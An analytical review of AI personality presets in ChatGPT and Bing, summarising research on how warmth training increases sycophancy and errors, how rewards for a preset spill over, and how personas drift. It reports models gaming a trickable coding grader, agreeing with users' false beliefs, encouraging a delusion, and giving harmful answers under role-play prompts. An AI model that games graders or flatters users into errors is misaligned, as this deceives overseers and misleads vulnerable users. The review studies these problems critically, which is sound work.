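Only OpenAI has seen the reward, the training data and the traffic for each preset, so outsiders can't check its explanation. They can confirm that creature words increased. Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted their use across GPT models and said it had given GPT-5.5 no instruction against them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, however, describes about an hour of attempts that barely got the newest model to mention a goblin. Asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. The piece treats this as evidence against a training reward as the cause, but OpenAI identified one shortly afterwards. Direct questions about goblins are evidently a poor test for a habit that appears in metaphors.

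OpenAI was fairly cautious, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy's training. The most convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often goblins appear under Default. OpenAI reported no such experiment, which would be very expensive for a model of that size.

Goblin metaphors may also have spread easily because OpenAI had no apparent reason to penalise them before the investigation. It does train its models specifically against cruelty, dangerous advice and flattery, and that training could stop a harmful trait from spreading beyond a preset, or at least help someone notice it sooner.

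In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harmful habits spread beyond the persona prompt used in training more than talk of goblins did. After training under distinct persona prompts, models confirmed users' wrong sums in 67.1 per cent of cases under the training prompt and 46.1 per cent under others, though some of that sycophancy may have been there before training. The rate of cheating on coding tests was 78.0 per cent under the training prompt and still 27.0 per cent under others.

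Training with rewards also caused behaviour to spread beyond the prompt used in training. The researchers rewarded a model for solving programming problems under a prompt that called it an expert programmer, using a grader that it could trick. It learned to cheat in 49.8 per cent of answers under that prompt, and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that told it not to. Penalising the model for departing from its original default behaviour cut cheating to 0.2 per cent or less under every prompt they reported, while largely preserving the improvement in its programming. Spillover can therefore include cheating as well as harmless words, at least in small models, and developers can reduce it in ways other than deleting a preset.

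### The preset as a tracer

The episode is also an argument for presets. Because Nerdy had its own prompt and traffic, OpenAI could see that a small part of ChatGPT was producing most of the goblins, which led investigators to the reward. If OpenAI had rewarded the same playful style in a single default persona, goblins might have become more common for all users at once, leaving investigators no cluster to trace. The faulty reward of April 2025 did affect the default model, and OpenAI had to replace that model for everyone. In March 2026, it could remove the worst source of goblins by withdrawing the Nerdy preset.

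But the faulty reward existed only because OpenAI was training a preset, so the preset menu deserves limited credit for helping to reveal a problem it had helped to create. The clue also came late, since OpenAI first counted uses of "goblin" in November and connected them to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4 arrived in March. An earlier comparison between presets might not have identified Nerdy as the source, if it was then using the word only about three times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. The comparison could still have prompted investigators to check the Nerdy reward before they started training GPT-5.5, and so spared users who had never chosen the preset.

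## Controlled experiments on tone, warmth and persona

OpenAI traced its goblin problem to how it had trained a preset. Whether an assistant's accuracy varies by preset is a separate question. Researchers compared Bing's three modes on the same questions, and others have since made models warmer, colder or more agreeable to see what else changes.

### The same questions in Creative, Balanced and Precise

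Three studies tested all of Bing's modes on questions with known answers. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues, 2025) used 188 questions from Japan's 2023 licensing exam for dietitians. *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) altered statements from Wikipedia, for example by changing a date or adding an invented detail, and checked whether Bing still judged them correctly. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025) asked Bing whether each of 30 popular dietary supplements works against six conditions, and two physicians compared the answers with published evidence.

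| Study | Questions | Creative | Balanced | Precise | Difference between modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagamori and colleagues | 188 | 61.4% | 43.3% | 66.2% | Balanced clearly lower; the other two too close to separate |
| Hu and colleagues | 534 | 78.2% | 76.7% | 81.5% | Borderline at most |
| Liu and colleagues | 180 | 36.1% | 31.7% | 31.7% | Not significant (P = 0.59) |

The pass mark in the dietitian exam is 60 per cent, so Precise and Creative passed and Balanced failed. Tone is an unlikely cause of the difference. Balanced scored almost the same as the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5 and got 42.8 per cent. Balanced also took an average of 23 seconds per answer, compared with 56 for Precise and 71 for Creative. We would expect both results if Microsoft ran Balanced partly on a faster, weaker model, which fits what Parakhin had posted about the modes.

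Balanced, Bing's default mode, was also the least consistent. Nagamori and colleagues asked 30 of the questions ten times each and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 2.32 (all five options equally often). Balanced scored 1.33, Precise 0.84 and Creative 0.67.

On the altered statements, Precise looked up three or four keywords from the user's text and Balanced only one, according to Hu and colleagues. Precise's citations supported 76.7 per cent of its statements, compared with 69.2 per cent for Balanced and 59.6 per cent for Creative. If Precise did resist false details slightly better, the extra searching may explain why. Chance alone would produce a gap of 4.8 points about one time in twenty with this many independent questions, and these weren't independent, because they all came from 43 original statements.

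In the supplement study, Liu and colleagues sorted every answer into "effective", "uncertain" or "ineffective", so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. No mode did noticeably better than that, so we can't learn much about the modes from their accuracy scores. But the modes made quite different kinds of mistakes. The physicians found good evidence for only 3 of the 180 pairs of supplement and condition. Balanced rated the supplement effective in 86 cases and Precise in 81, but Creative did so in only 53 and more often rated the evidence uncertain. Someone deciding whether to buy a supplement for diabetes would have been better off with Creative.

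Precise's caution evidently depended on the subject. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, which tested how well chatbots assess social situations, reports that Precise tended not to commit to one of the answer options.

These results describe modes that Microsoft has since removed from the consumer version of Copilot. They are also poor evidence about tone, because the modes could run on different models and Microsoft updated them separately. In late September 2023, it finished a large upgrade to Precise alone. Search Engine Roundtable reported that the upgrade brought better answers but no new features. Liu and colleagues collected their answers between July and September, so Precise may have changed during that period. They also wrote that all three modes shared one model, which conflicts with what the head of Bing had said publicly.

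### Few tests of ChatGPT's presets

Researchers don't seem to have published a similar comparison of ChatGPT's presets on accuracy, sycophancy, refusals or replies to people in distress. One likely reason is that the presets are part of the chat product, while researchers usually use the API and write the system prompt themselves. OpenAI can also reword a preset or replace its underlying model before a study comes out.

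The closest thing to such a test is *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). Researchers built personas on one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing only the system prompt. Besides a baseline, they wrote an objective persona that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. They checked the personas on existing benchmarks, then had people discuss opinions and work on writing with them.

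However, these personas differ from one another much more than ChatGPT's presets do. The researchers told the strongly sycophantic persona to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy, so it is following instructions when it endorses a false statement. OpenAI doesn't describe any of its presets that way. For a preset like Friendly, we would want to know whether the model agrees more often when its instructions ask only for warmth.

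### Training models to be warmer

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have studied warmth in more detail than anyone else. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests the assumption that a developer can change a model's style without affecting its substance. It cites OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's personalities as an example.

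The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

Each model then answered 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates in every subject, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points.

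The paper's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points. This range presumably applies to particular models or harder conditions, since all four averages for plain questions are below 10. The smaller figure is the fairer summary.

Some of the errors are easy to miss because the answers sound considerate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint of the same study, includes samples from the warm models. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were absolutely right, and named John Swinney. Alex Salmond was the leader who resigned, and Swinney succeeded him. The question mentioned no earlier answer.

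The team's own summary, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives another example. Most models identify the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack as a hoax. A warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack", which encourages a dangerous belief without quite endorsing it.

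### When the user is sad or wrong

People don't usually talk to an assistant in exam questions, so the researchers added a sentence to each question that expressed a feeling, described the user's relationship with the model, or said how much depended on the answer. In other versions the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rate was than the originals'.

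| What the user added | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much depends on the answer | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from separate calculations. In the calculation that combined beliefs with emotions, the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion, while anger and happiness had no clear effect. When the user was sad, warmth added about one error in every eight answers. If the warm models had simply become less knowledgeable, their errors should not have depended so much on the user's mood. It seems more likely that they had become reluctant to contradict unhappy users.

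Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so the text that models learn from may contain many statements that are kind but inaccurate. Human raters may also have rated warm answers above correct ones when developers trained the original models. Either way, training for more warmth could strengthen an existing tendency to put warmth above accuracy. We can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

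The researchers ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. Warm models gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

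In the most useful check, the team trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to be cold instead of warm, using replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 per cent of the conditions tested, so retraining a model's style doesn't necessarily damage its accuracy.

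The cold replies also help address the possibility that the models learned factual mistakes from the warm replies. The team checked only a small sample of GPT-4o's warm rewrites by hand, so the rewriting could have introduced such mistakes. But according to the preprint, the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any mistakes should have carried over, and the models trained on the cold replies did not get worse.

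The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may still have differed in more than warmth. A cold reply that gets straight to the point, for example, also has less room to hedge a correction. Separating warmth from these other differences may not matter much to a developer who writes presets, since users who ask for a friendly assistant want the whole manner, not warmth alone.

### Warmth from a prompt alone

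Selecting a preset doesn't retrain the model, so the most relevant result for ChatGPT's users comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy could still fall, but by less than after training, and the effect varied more between models and tasks. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user had stated a false belief.

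The prompt told the models to talk to users like their "closest and most supportive friend", to reassure them, and to validate their feelings. It ended with the reminder "Focus on transforming only your communication style", but the models sometimes became less accurate anyway. A developer who writes the same reminder into a preset therefore can't assume that the model will follow it.

Other research suggests that the effect of a persona prompt depends heavily on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested several models with personas that differed in agreeableness and measured how often the models validated a user's opinion. In some models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. In others, they were less sycophantic or there was no relationship. The models' baseline rates of sycophancy ranged from 12 to 100 per cent, and a persona can't increase a rate that is already 100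 per cent.

Some models were less sycophantic with an explicit persona than with a generic prompt. This modestly supports the hope that presets could repair a bad default, but a developer would have to test for the effect on each new model. The researchers also recommend that prompts for agreeable characters include an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy". That sounds sensible, although the reminder in the warmth experiment is a reason not to rely on a single sentence.

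Prompts that make a model sound like an expert don't necessarily make it more accurate either. Nagamori and colleagues told the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT that it was a highly experienced registered dietitian, then repeated the exam. Its score did not improve, even when they named a specialism to match the subject of the question. Giving it the correct answers and short explanations in advance raised its score only from 42.8 to 53.5 per cent, so this was a weak model by today's standards.

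### Friendly, Efficient and the claim about style

OpenAI's statement that presets leave abilities and safety rules unchanged could still be true given the results of all these experiments. The warm models passed the usual tests of ability and refused as many harmful requests as before, but they gave correct answers less often when doing so meant disappointing someone. A developer who checked a preset only with standard benchmarks could honestly report that it had changed only the style, while sad or mistaken users were getting worse answers.

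We can't assume the figures apply to ChatGPT's Friendly preset. All five models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since trained its models against sycophancy. The instructions behind Friendly are probably milder than telling a model to act as someone's closest friend, and OpenAI wants the preset to bring up trade-offs, which could counteract the tendency to please users. I expect selecting Friendly on a current model to have an effect smaller than 7 points, possibly zero. Somebody should still measure it, with questions from users who are upset or mistaken as well as plain ones.

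How relevant each experiment is to Friendly also depends on whether OpenAI rewarded its models for performing that preset well, as it did for Nerdy. If Friendly is only text in a prompt, the weaker and less consistent results of the prompt experiment are the better guide. If OpenAI also rewarded warmth under that prompt, the results for trained models become more relevant, perhaps even for people who chose another preset.

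The evidence is more reassuring about blunt presets. Cold training did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, so someone who switches to Efficient to avoid flattery probably won't get less accurate answers, except that putting the answer before the reasoning may reduce accuracy. Switching to a warm preset is riskier, because people may be most inclined to choose one when they are unhappy, which is when warmth did the most harm in the experiments.

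### Drift in longer conversations

All the warmth experiments used single messages, so they don't show how a model behaves after an hour of conversation, the conditions under which Bing's chatbot failed with Roose. Research on persona drift uses longer exchanges and often examines the model's internals as well as its replies.

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A trait such as sycophancy can correspond to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers find this direction, roughly, by subtracting the model's average activations when it doesn't show the trait from its average activations when it does. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a team that included Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used such directions to track and adjust sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026)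 reports that the team could also detect when further training had shifted a model's character, and that it proposed countering the shift during training. A developer could in principle use the same method to check whether selecting a warm preset moves a model towards sycophancy.

Lu and colleagues applied the idea to whole characters. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions using five different prompts for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the ordinary helpful assistant, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards, tricksters and ghosts at the other. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average role to the default persona,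 which let them measure how far a reply had moved from the default.

They then recorded how the models moved along this axis in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. There were 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default persona when helping with code or writing. All three drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, with all three simulated users, even though the users weren't trying to make them do so.

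The user's latest message mattered more than the length of the conversation. The message's content explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. Messages that disclosed painful feelings or pressed the model about its inner life led to replies far from the default, while practical requests led to replies close to it.

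Roose's conversation only partly fits this result. His practical question about a rake made the assistant sensible again, but only briefly, so earlier messages must still have some influence. The result does suggest that Microsoft's cap on turns worked indirectly, by leaving less time to reach the subjects that cause drift. A user could still raise one of those subjects in the first message.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen and the other models to play a role in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the default assistant persona, the more likely the model was to give a harmful answer. The correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default but the demon gave more harmful answers.

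"Sarcastic", "irreverent" and "flippant" were among the traits least like Llama's default persona, and Qwen's list included "irreverent" and "goofy". These words would suit playful presets such as Cynical or Quirky. "Supportive" and "patient" were among the traits most like Llama's default, so a friendly preset may hardly move a model along the axis. A sarcastic persona may therefore start closer to the region where models misbehave, whereas a warm one may stay near the default and still agree with users too readily. Nobody appears to have measured ChatGPT's presets in this way, and OpenAI may have trained its models to be sarcastic without misbehaving.

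A preset that consists of a system prompt can also weaken during a conversation. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier research by Li and others found that models kept to a system-prompt persona noticeably less well after only a few turns, because they paid less attention to the prompt as the conversation grew. If that still holds, an assistant set to Efficient could become chattier during a long conversation. Current models follow instructions much better than older ones, so the effect may have shrunk.

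Neither line of research shows whether presets reduce drift. Lu and colleagues gave the models no system prompt in their long conversations, so they measured drift from the default persona rather than from a chosen one. Testing presets would require repeating those conversations with a preset's instructions and comparing how far the models drift. The tools for this exist, at least for open models.

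### Limiting how far a model can move

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop drift directly, with a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, software checks how far its activations lie along the Assistant Axis and corrects them if they fall below a set minimum:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the position is 2. The bracket gives −3, so the software adds 3 units in the assistant direction, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the bracket gives 0 and the activations stay the same. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

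The researchers tested capping with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would go along with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the prompts had succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so after a 60 per cent cut about a quarter to a third would still produce harmful answers. The researchers also chose the best of many settings partly by these same scores, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

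The evidence for capping's effect on drift itself comes from a few case studies. In one conversation, a user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of machine consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another conversation, Llama supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

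The users were simulated, and the researchers replayed the same user messages in both versions, so we don't know how a real person would have responded to the more careful answers. None of the models was among the most advanced of its time, and none used extended reasoning. According to the paper, making the method work in a commercial product is still an open problem.

Still, capping has an advantage over a preset's instructions because it acts on the model's internal state at every token, whatever the conversation contains. Only someone with access to the model's internals can apply it, which for ChatGPT means OpenAI.

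Capping might also interfere with the presets. The researchers set the minimum at about the average position of the default persona, and a sarcastic or whimsical character would presumably fall below that much of the time. Capping could then make Cynical sound more like Default. One case study suggests that a capped model can still take on a persona, at least in part. Told to play a broker of inside information, the capped Qwen accepted the role but directed the user to ethical alternatives or refused to help.

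## Who uses presets and whom people blame for errors

A preset's instructions reach only the people who select it, so its effect on the public depends on how many people select it and who they are. Microsoft and OpenAI have each disclosed one relevant figure, and both figures suggest that most people stay with the default, or at least with one familiar option. There is more research on control, trust and blame, but nearly all of it is about other kinds of systems.

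### How many people leave the default

Balanced accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of Bing's use, and each other mode for about 15 per cent. Parakhin attributed this to Balanced being both the default and the fastest mode, Search Engine Roundtable reported in November 2023. So we can't tell how many people wanted its speed and how many had never touched the selector. Microsoft could have found out by making Precise the default for a random group of users, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

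OpenAI's figure of 2.5 per cent for Nerdy is a share of ChatGPT's responses, not of its users. If Nerdy's users each received twice as many responses as other users, they would have made up about 1.3 per cent of users, which is still about 10 million people in a product with 800 million weekly users.

Nerdy was only one of seven alternatives to Default. If all seven had been equally popular, together they would have produced 17.5 per cent of responses, but OpenAI hasn't said how Nerdy's popularity compared with the others'. Neither company seems to have published the share of users who have ever changed a personality setting.

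In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had customized an AI system, and had to turn away many volunteers who hadn't clearly done so. Of 1,071 people who already used such systems, 858 (80 per cent) answered "no", "not sure" or "maybe" when asked if they had personalized one in a lasting way. This gives only a rough idea of how many people don't customize, and isn't a reliable estimate for the public. The volunteers came from a site that pays people to take part in research, and those who qualified for the full survey earned more. The question also gave custom instructions and self-made characters as examples, so someone who had only picked Friendly from a menu might have answered "no".

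If most people keep the default, improving it matters more than improving the presets. Suppose that nine in ten conversations use the default and that conversations fail equally often with and without a preset. Cutting the default's failures by 10 per cent would then prevent as many failures as cutting the presets' failures by 90 per cent.

A menu of presets could make the default harder to improve. People who dislike flattery have the most reason to switch to a preset like Candid, and once they switch, they stop clicking thumbs-down on the default's compliments. If the developer trains the default on the remaining users' feedback, most of that feedback will come from people who don't mind being flattered. This is speculative, and a developer could correct for it by weighting the feedback or ignoring it. But OpenAI has found that training on users' clicks can push a model towards sycophancy.

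### When people who want reassurance choose warmth

People don't choose presets at random, so harm can concentrate in one group while the overall rate stays the same. In an invented example with 1,000 users, 100 come to the assistant for reassurance and 400 dislike flattery. The table shows how many in each group receive a harmfully flattering answer in a month.

| Group | Default only | With a menu | Choice from the menu |
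|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who want reassurance | 4 | 8 | Warmest tone, which doubles their risk |
| 400 who dislike flattery | 4 | 0 | Blunt tone, which removes their risk |
| 500 others | 5 | 5 | Default |
| Total | 13 | 13 | |

The menu would raise the share of harm suffered by people who wanted reassurance from 31 to 62 per cent, and they may be the people least able to cope with it. A developer who tracked only total harm would conclude that the menu had made no difference.

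Self-selection also distorts comparisons between presets. In the example, 8 per cent of people who choose the warm tone receive a harmful answer, compared with 1 per cent of those who keep the default. The warm tone only doubles the risk for the people who choose it. The rest of the eightfold difference arises because these people would have been at higher risk than the others even with the default.

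The survey by Skjuve and colleagues gives some support to the assumption that people who want comfort choose warmth. Of the 169 people in the final sample, most of whom had customized ChatGPT or another OpenAI service, 40 per cent customized their assistant partly for emotional support or companionship. They asked for patience, empathy and a non-judgmental manner, and some mentioned loneliness, depression, anxiety or addiction. The experiments with sad users suggest that a warm model may be least accurate in these circumstances.

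Nineteen per cent of participants used the same tools to get more pushback, including one who asked for an assistant that would be harsh when tasks went unfinished. Another preferred a colder assistant because it made them "feel a bit more in control". Participants could give several reasons, so some may have wanted both comfort and criticism. The researchers got these percentages by sorting written answers from people who had gone to some trouble to customize an assistant. People who click on a preset may have weaker or different motives.

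Some participants also customized their assistants to get the same behaviour in every session and fewer unwanted changes of tone. One said that an AI without customization sometimes understood the same request differently. Skjuve and colleagues didn't measure whether customized assistants behaved more consistently. About 70 per cent of participants had revised their settings, which would have caused some of the later changes in their assistants' behaviour.

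### A small amount of control

None of the experiments on control described here tested ChatGPT's or Copilot's menu. The best-known one, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), used a statistical model rather than a chatbot. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They could rely on the model, but knew its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

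In the first experiment, which had 288 participants, 32 per cent of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged chose to use the model. When participants could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent did. The difference was smaller in a second experiment with 816 participants, where the figures were 47 and 70 per cent. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Among people who could move the predictions by 10 percentiles, 71 per cent chose the model, compared with 68 per cent of those who could move them by 2.

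In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to a forecasting method and let them choose a new one after ten predictions. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model relative to their own judgement. Thirty per cent of them then chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12 per cent of those who had no control. Their adjustments did not improve the predictions, and people who could change the model's predictions freely made larger errors in the first round than people who could not change them.

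If the same is true of assistants, a menu that changes very little could make people noticeably more tolerant of a flawed assistant. This tolerance was useful in the experiments because the model predicted better than most participants, but it would be less useful if it let a developer postpone fixing a fault. The comparison is loose because Dietvorst and colleagues let people correct the answer itself, whereas someone who chooses Quirky changes how an answer sounds before seeing it.

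The experiment closest to a preset menu used sliders instead of ready-made tones. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and set eight of its traits, such as decency, vibrancy and subservience, from 1 to 5. The software added descriptions of the chosen levels to the prompt with every message, which resembles how a text-based preset works. Participants rated their trust in this chatbot 0.28 points higher than the general trust in AI they had reported beforehand.

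That increase is small and may have had little to do with the sliders. Every participant had them, so the study can't separate the effect of having control from the effect of using a competent chatbot for a while. The tasks were also mild. For emotional support, participants discussed an imaginary nightmare about a giant talking sandwich. Whatever the task, they tended to want a chatbot that was decent, engaging and helpful, and their preferences differed mainly on other traits, which is encouraging for anyone designing a default.

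### Ownership and forgiveness

Many people in the survey by Skjuve and colleagues felt that customizing their assistant gave them more control. Some trusted it more because they had set its tone, sources or limits, and one put its accuracy above 90 per cent. The researchers warn that this sense of control could be "pseudo-autonomy", in which people feel they are shaping the assistant while the company still controls its abilities and safety mechanisms. Setting a rule such as "check credible sources" may improve an answer, or it may only make the user less inclined to check it.

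Some participants also felt responsible for maintaining and refining what they had made. One compared admiring it to watching one's children do well at school. Others were unmoved, including one who said it was the same system beneath whatever "shell" they created.

In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of User-Participated Customization in Experiencing Chatbot Failure* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people who had customized a chatbot felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its failures, according to a summary by Skjuve and colleagues. The summary gives no sample or effect size, so it is evidence only of the effect's direction.

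This finding also bears most directly on whether having a choice shifts responsibility. A user who forgives a chatbot is less likely to complain, which gives the developer less reason to look for a fault. Users probably feel less ownership of a preset they chose in a few clicks than of instructions they wrote over several weeks. However, people in the forecasting experiments responded to very small amounts of control.

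Some research on "customization" isn't about users' choices. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT with a chatbot that a university had customized. Skjuve and colleagues also cite this study as evidence that customizing raises trust and reduces worry about false answers. But students and staff may have trusted their university more than a technology company, so the result doesn't show what effect a user's own choice has.

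### Who gets the blame

Observers who hear about a mistake may react differently from the person who used the system. The most relevant evidence comes from machines that a human can take over, such as self-driving cars. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports experiments in which people blamed the human more when the system had a manual mode, even if the human had no time or ability to use it. *The Illusion of Control*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, quotes the researchers as also concluding that a manual mode reduces blame for the manufacturer and the AI.

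People still wanted the manual mode even when the automatic one was more efficient. They were willing to pay extra for the option, although having it would make them look worse after an accident.

A tone menu gives a user much less control than a steering wheel gives a driver. Taking the wheel might prevent a crash, but a user can't count on avoiding a false answer by switching from Friendly to Efficient. Observers who understood this might not blame the user more for having the menu. But in the car experiments, a purely theoretical chance to intervene was enough to raise blame, which is a reason to doubt that observers would make this distinction.

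If the effect does carry over, it would also apply to people who kept the default tone, because they could have switched, just as the passenger could in theory have taken the wheel. Offering presets might then shift some blame onto nearly everyone who uses the product, even though few of them open the menu.

Observers sometimes blame the AI more than the user. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45, a fairly large difference (d = 0.66, where 0.5 is conventionally medium). They also saw the AI as more of a cause of the losses than the user.

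Someone who asks a friendly assistant about a headache has an equally innocent aim, so we might expect observers to blame the assistant more than the user. This is compatible with the results for manual modes, because adding a menu could raise the user's share of the blame and still leave it below the AI's. But the hacking experiment measured blame only for the user and the AI, and people who blame an AI system may not blame the company that built it.

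Blame may also depend on the kind of failure. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), an earlier set of experiments on harm caused by algorithms, found that blame for developers depended more on whether people thought a decision was unfair, and blame for users more on how harmful it seemed. Perceived harm accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in blame for users that other factors had left unexplained. An assistant that encourages a delusion is harmful without being obviously unfair, so users might get more of the blame for this than for a biased answer. The experiments involved different systems, so the pattern may not apply to chat.

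A fairly inexpensive experiment could test directly whether a preset menu changes whom people blame for a harmful answer. Researchers could show all participants the same answer and tell one group that the user had picked the tone, another that the user had kept the default although a menu was available, and a third that the product had no menu. Each participant would then rate how much the user, the assistant and the company were to blame. About 400 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (d = 0.2). The results would not settle whether the user deserved any extra blame that people assigned.

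### People prefer answers that take their side

Choice protects people from flattery only if they can recognise it and want less of it. The best evidence on this is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The paper studied "social sycophancy", where a model affirms the user's actions or self-image as well as agreeing with factual claims. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

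Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares the results for supportive replies with those for critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
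|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the supportive answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the supportive AI 6 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

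These experiments were about what an answer endorsed, but one result applies quite directly to presets. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote each reply in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to work as a remedy.

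This fits with the research on warm models. Making a model warmer can make it more likely to side with the user, but once it has done so, a cooler tone doesn't reduce the effect on the user. A preset such as Efficient would therefore help only if it changed what the model was willing to endorse. It might even backfire, because in the second experiment supportive replies had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. It seems plausible that a terse, professional tone makes an adviser seem more objective, but none of these experiments tested this.

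The live experiment also compared two sharply opposed versions of GPT-4o. According to an earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some people were presumably in the right, and it isn't surprising that they preferred the first. The researchers didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. The results therefore don't establish that people prefer flattery to a fair and tactful answer. All participants were in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did later.

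Stanford (2026) quoted Myra Cheng, the lead author, as saying that by default AI advice doesn't give people "tough love". A menu could offer it to those who want it, such as the 19 per cent in the customization survey who asked for pushback. But the need is hard to recognise. In the preprint, participants described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased about as often when it was sycophantic as when it wasn't. Someone who thinks they are already getting an honest opinion has little reason to look for a blunter setting.

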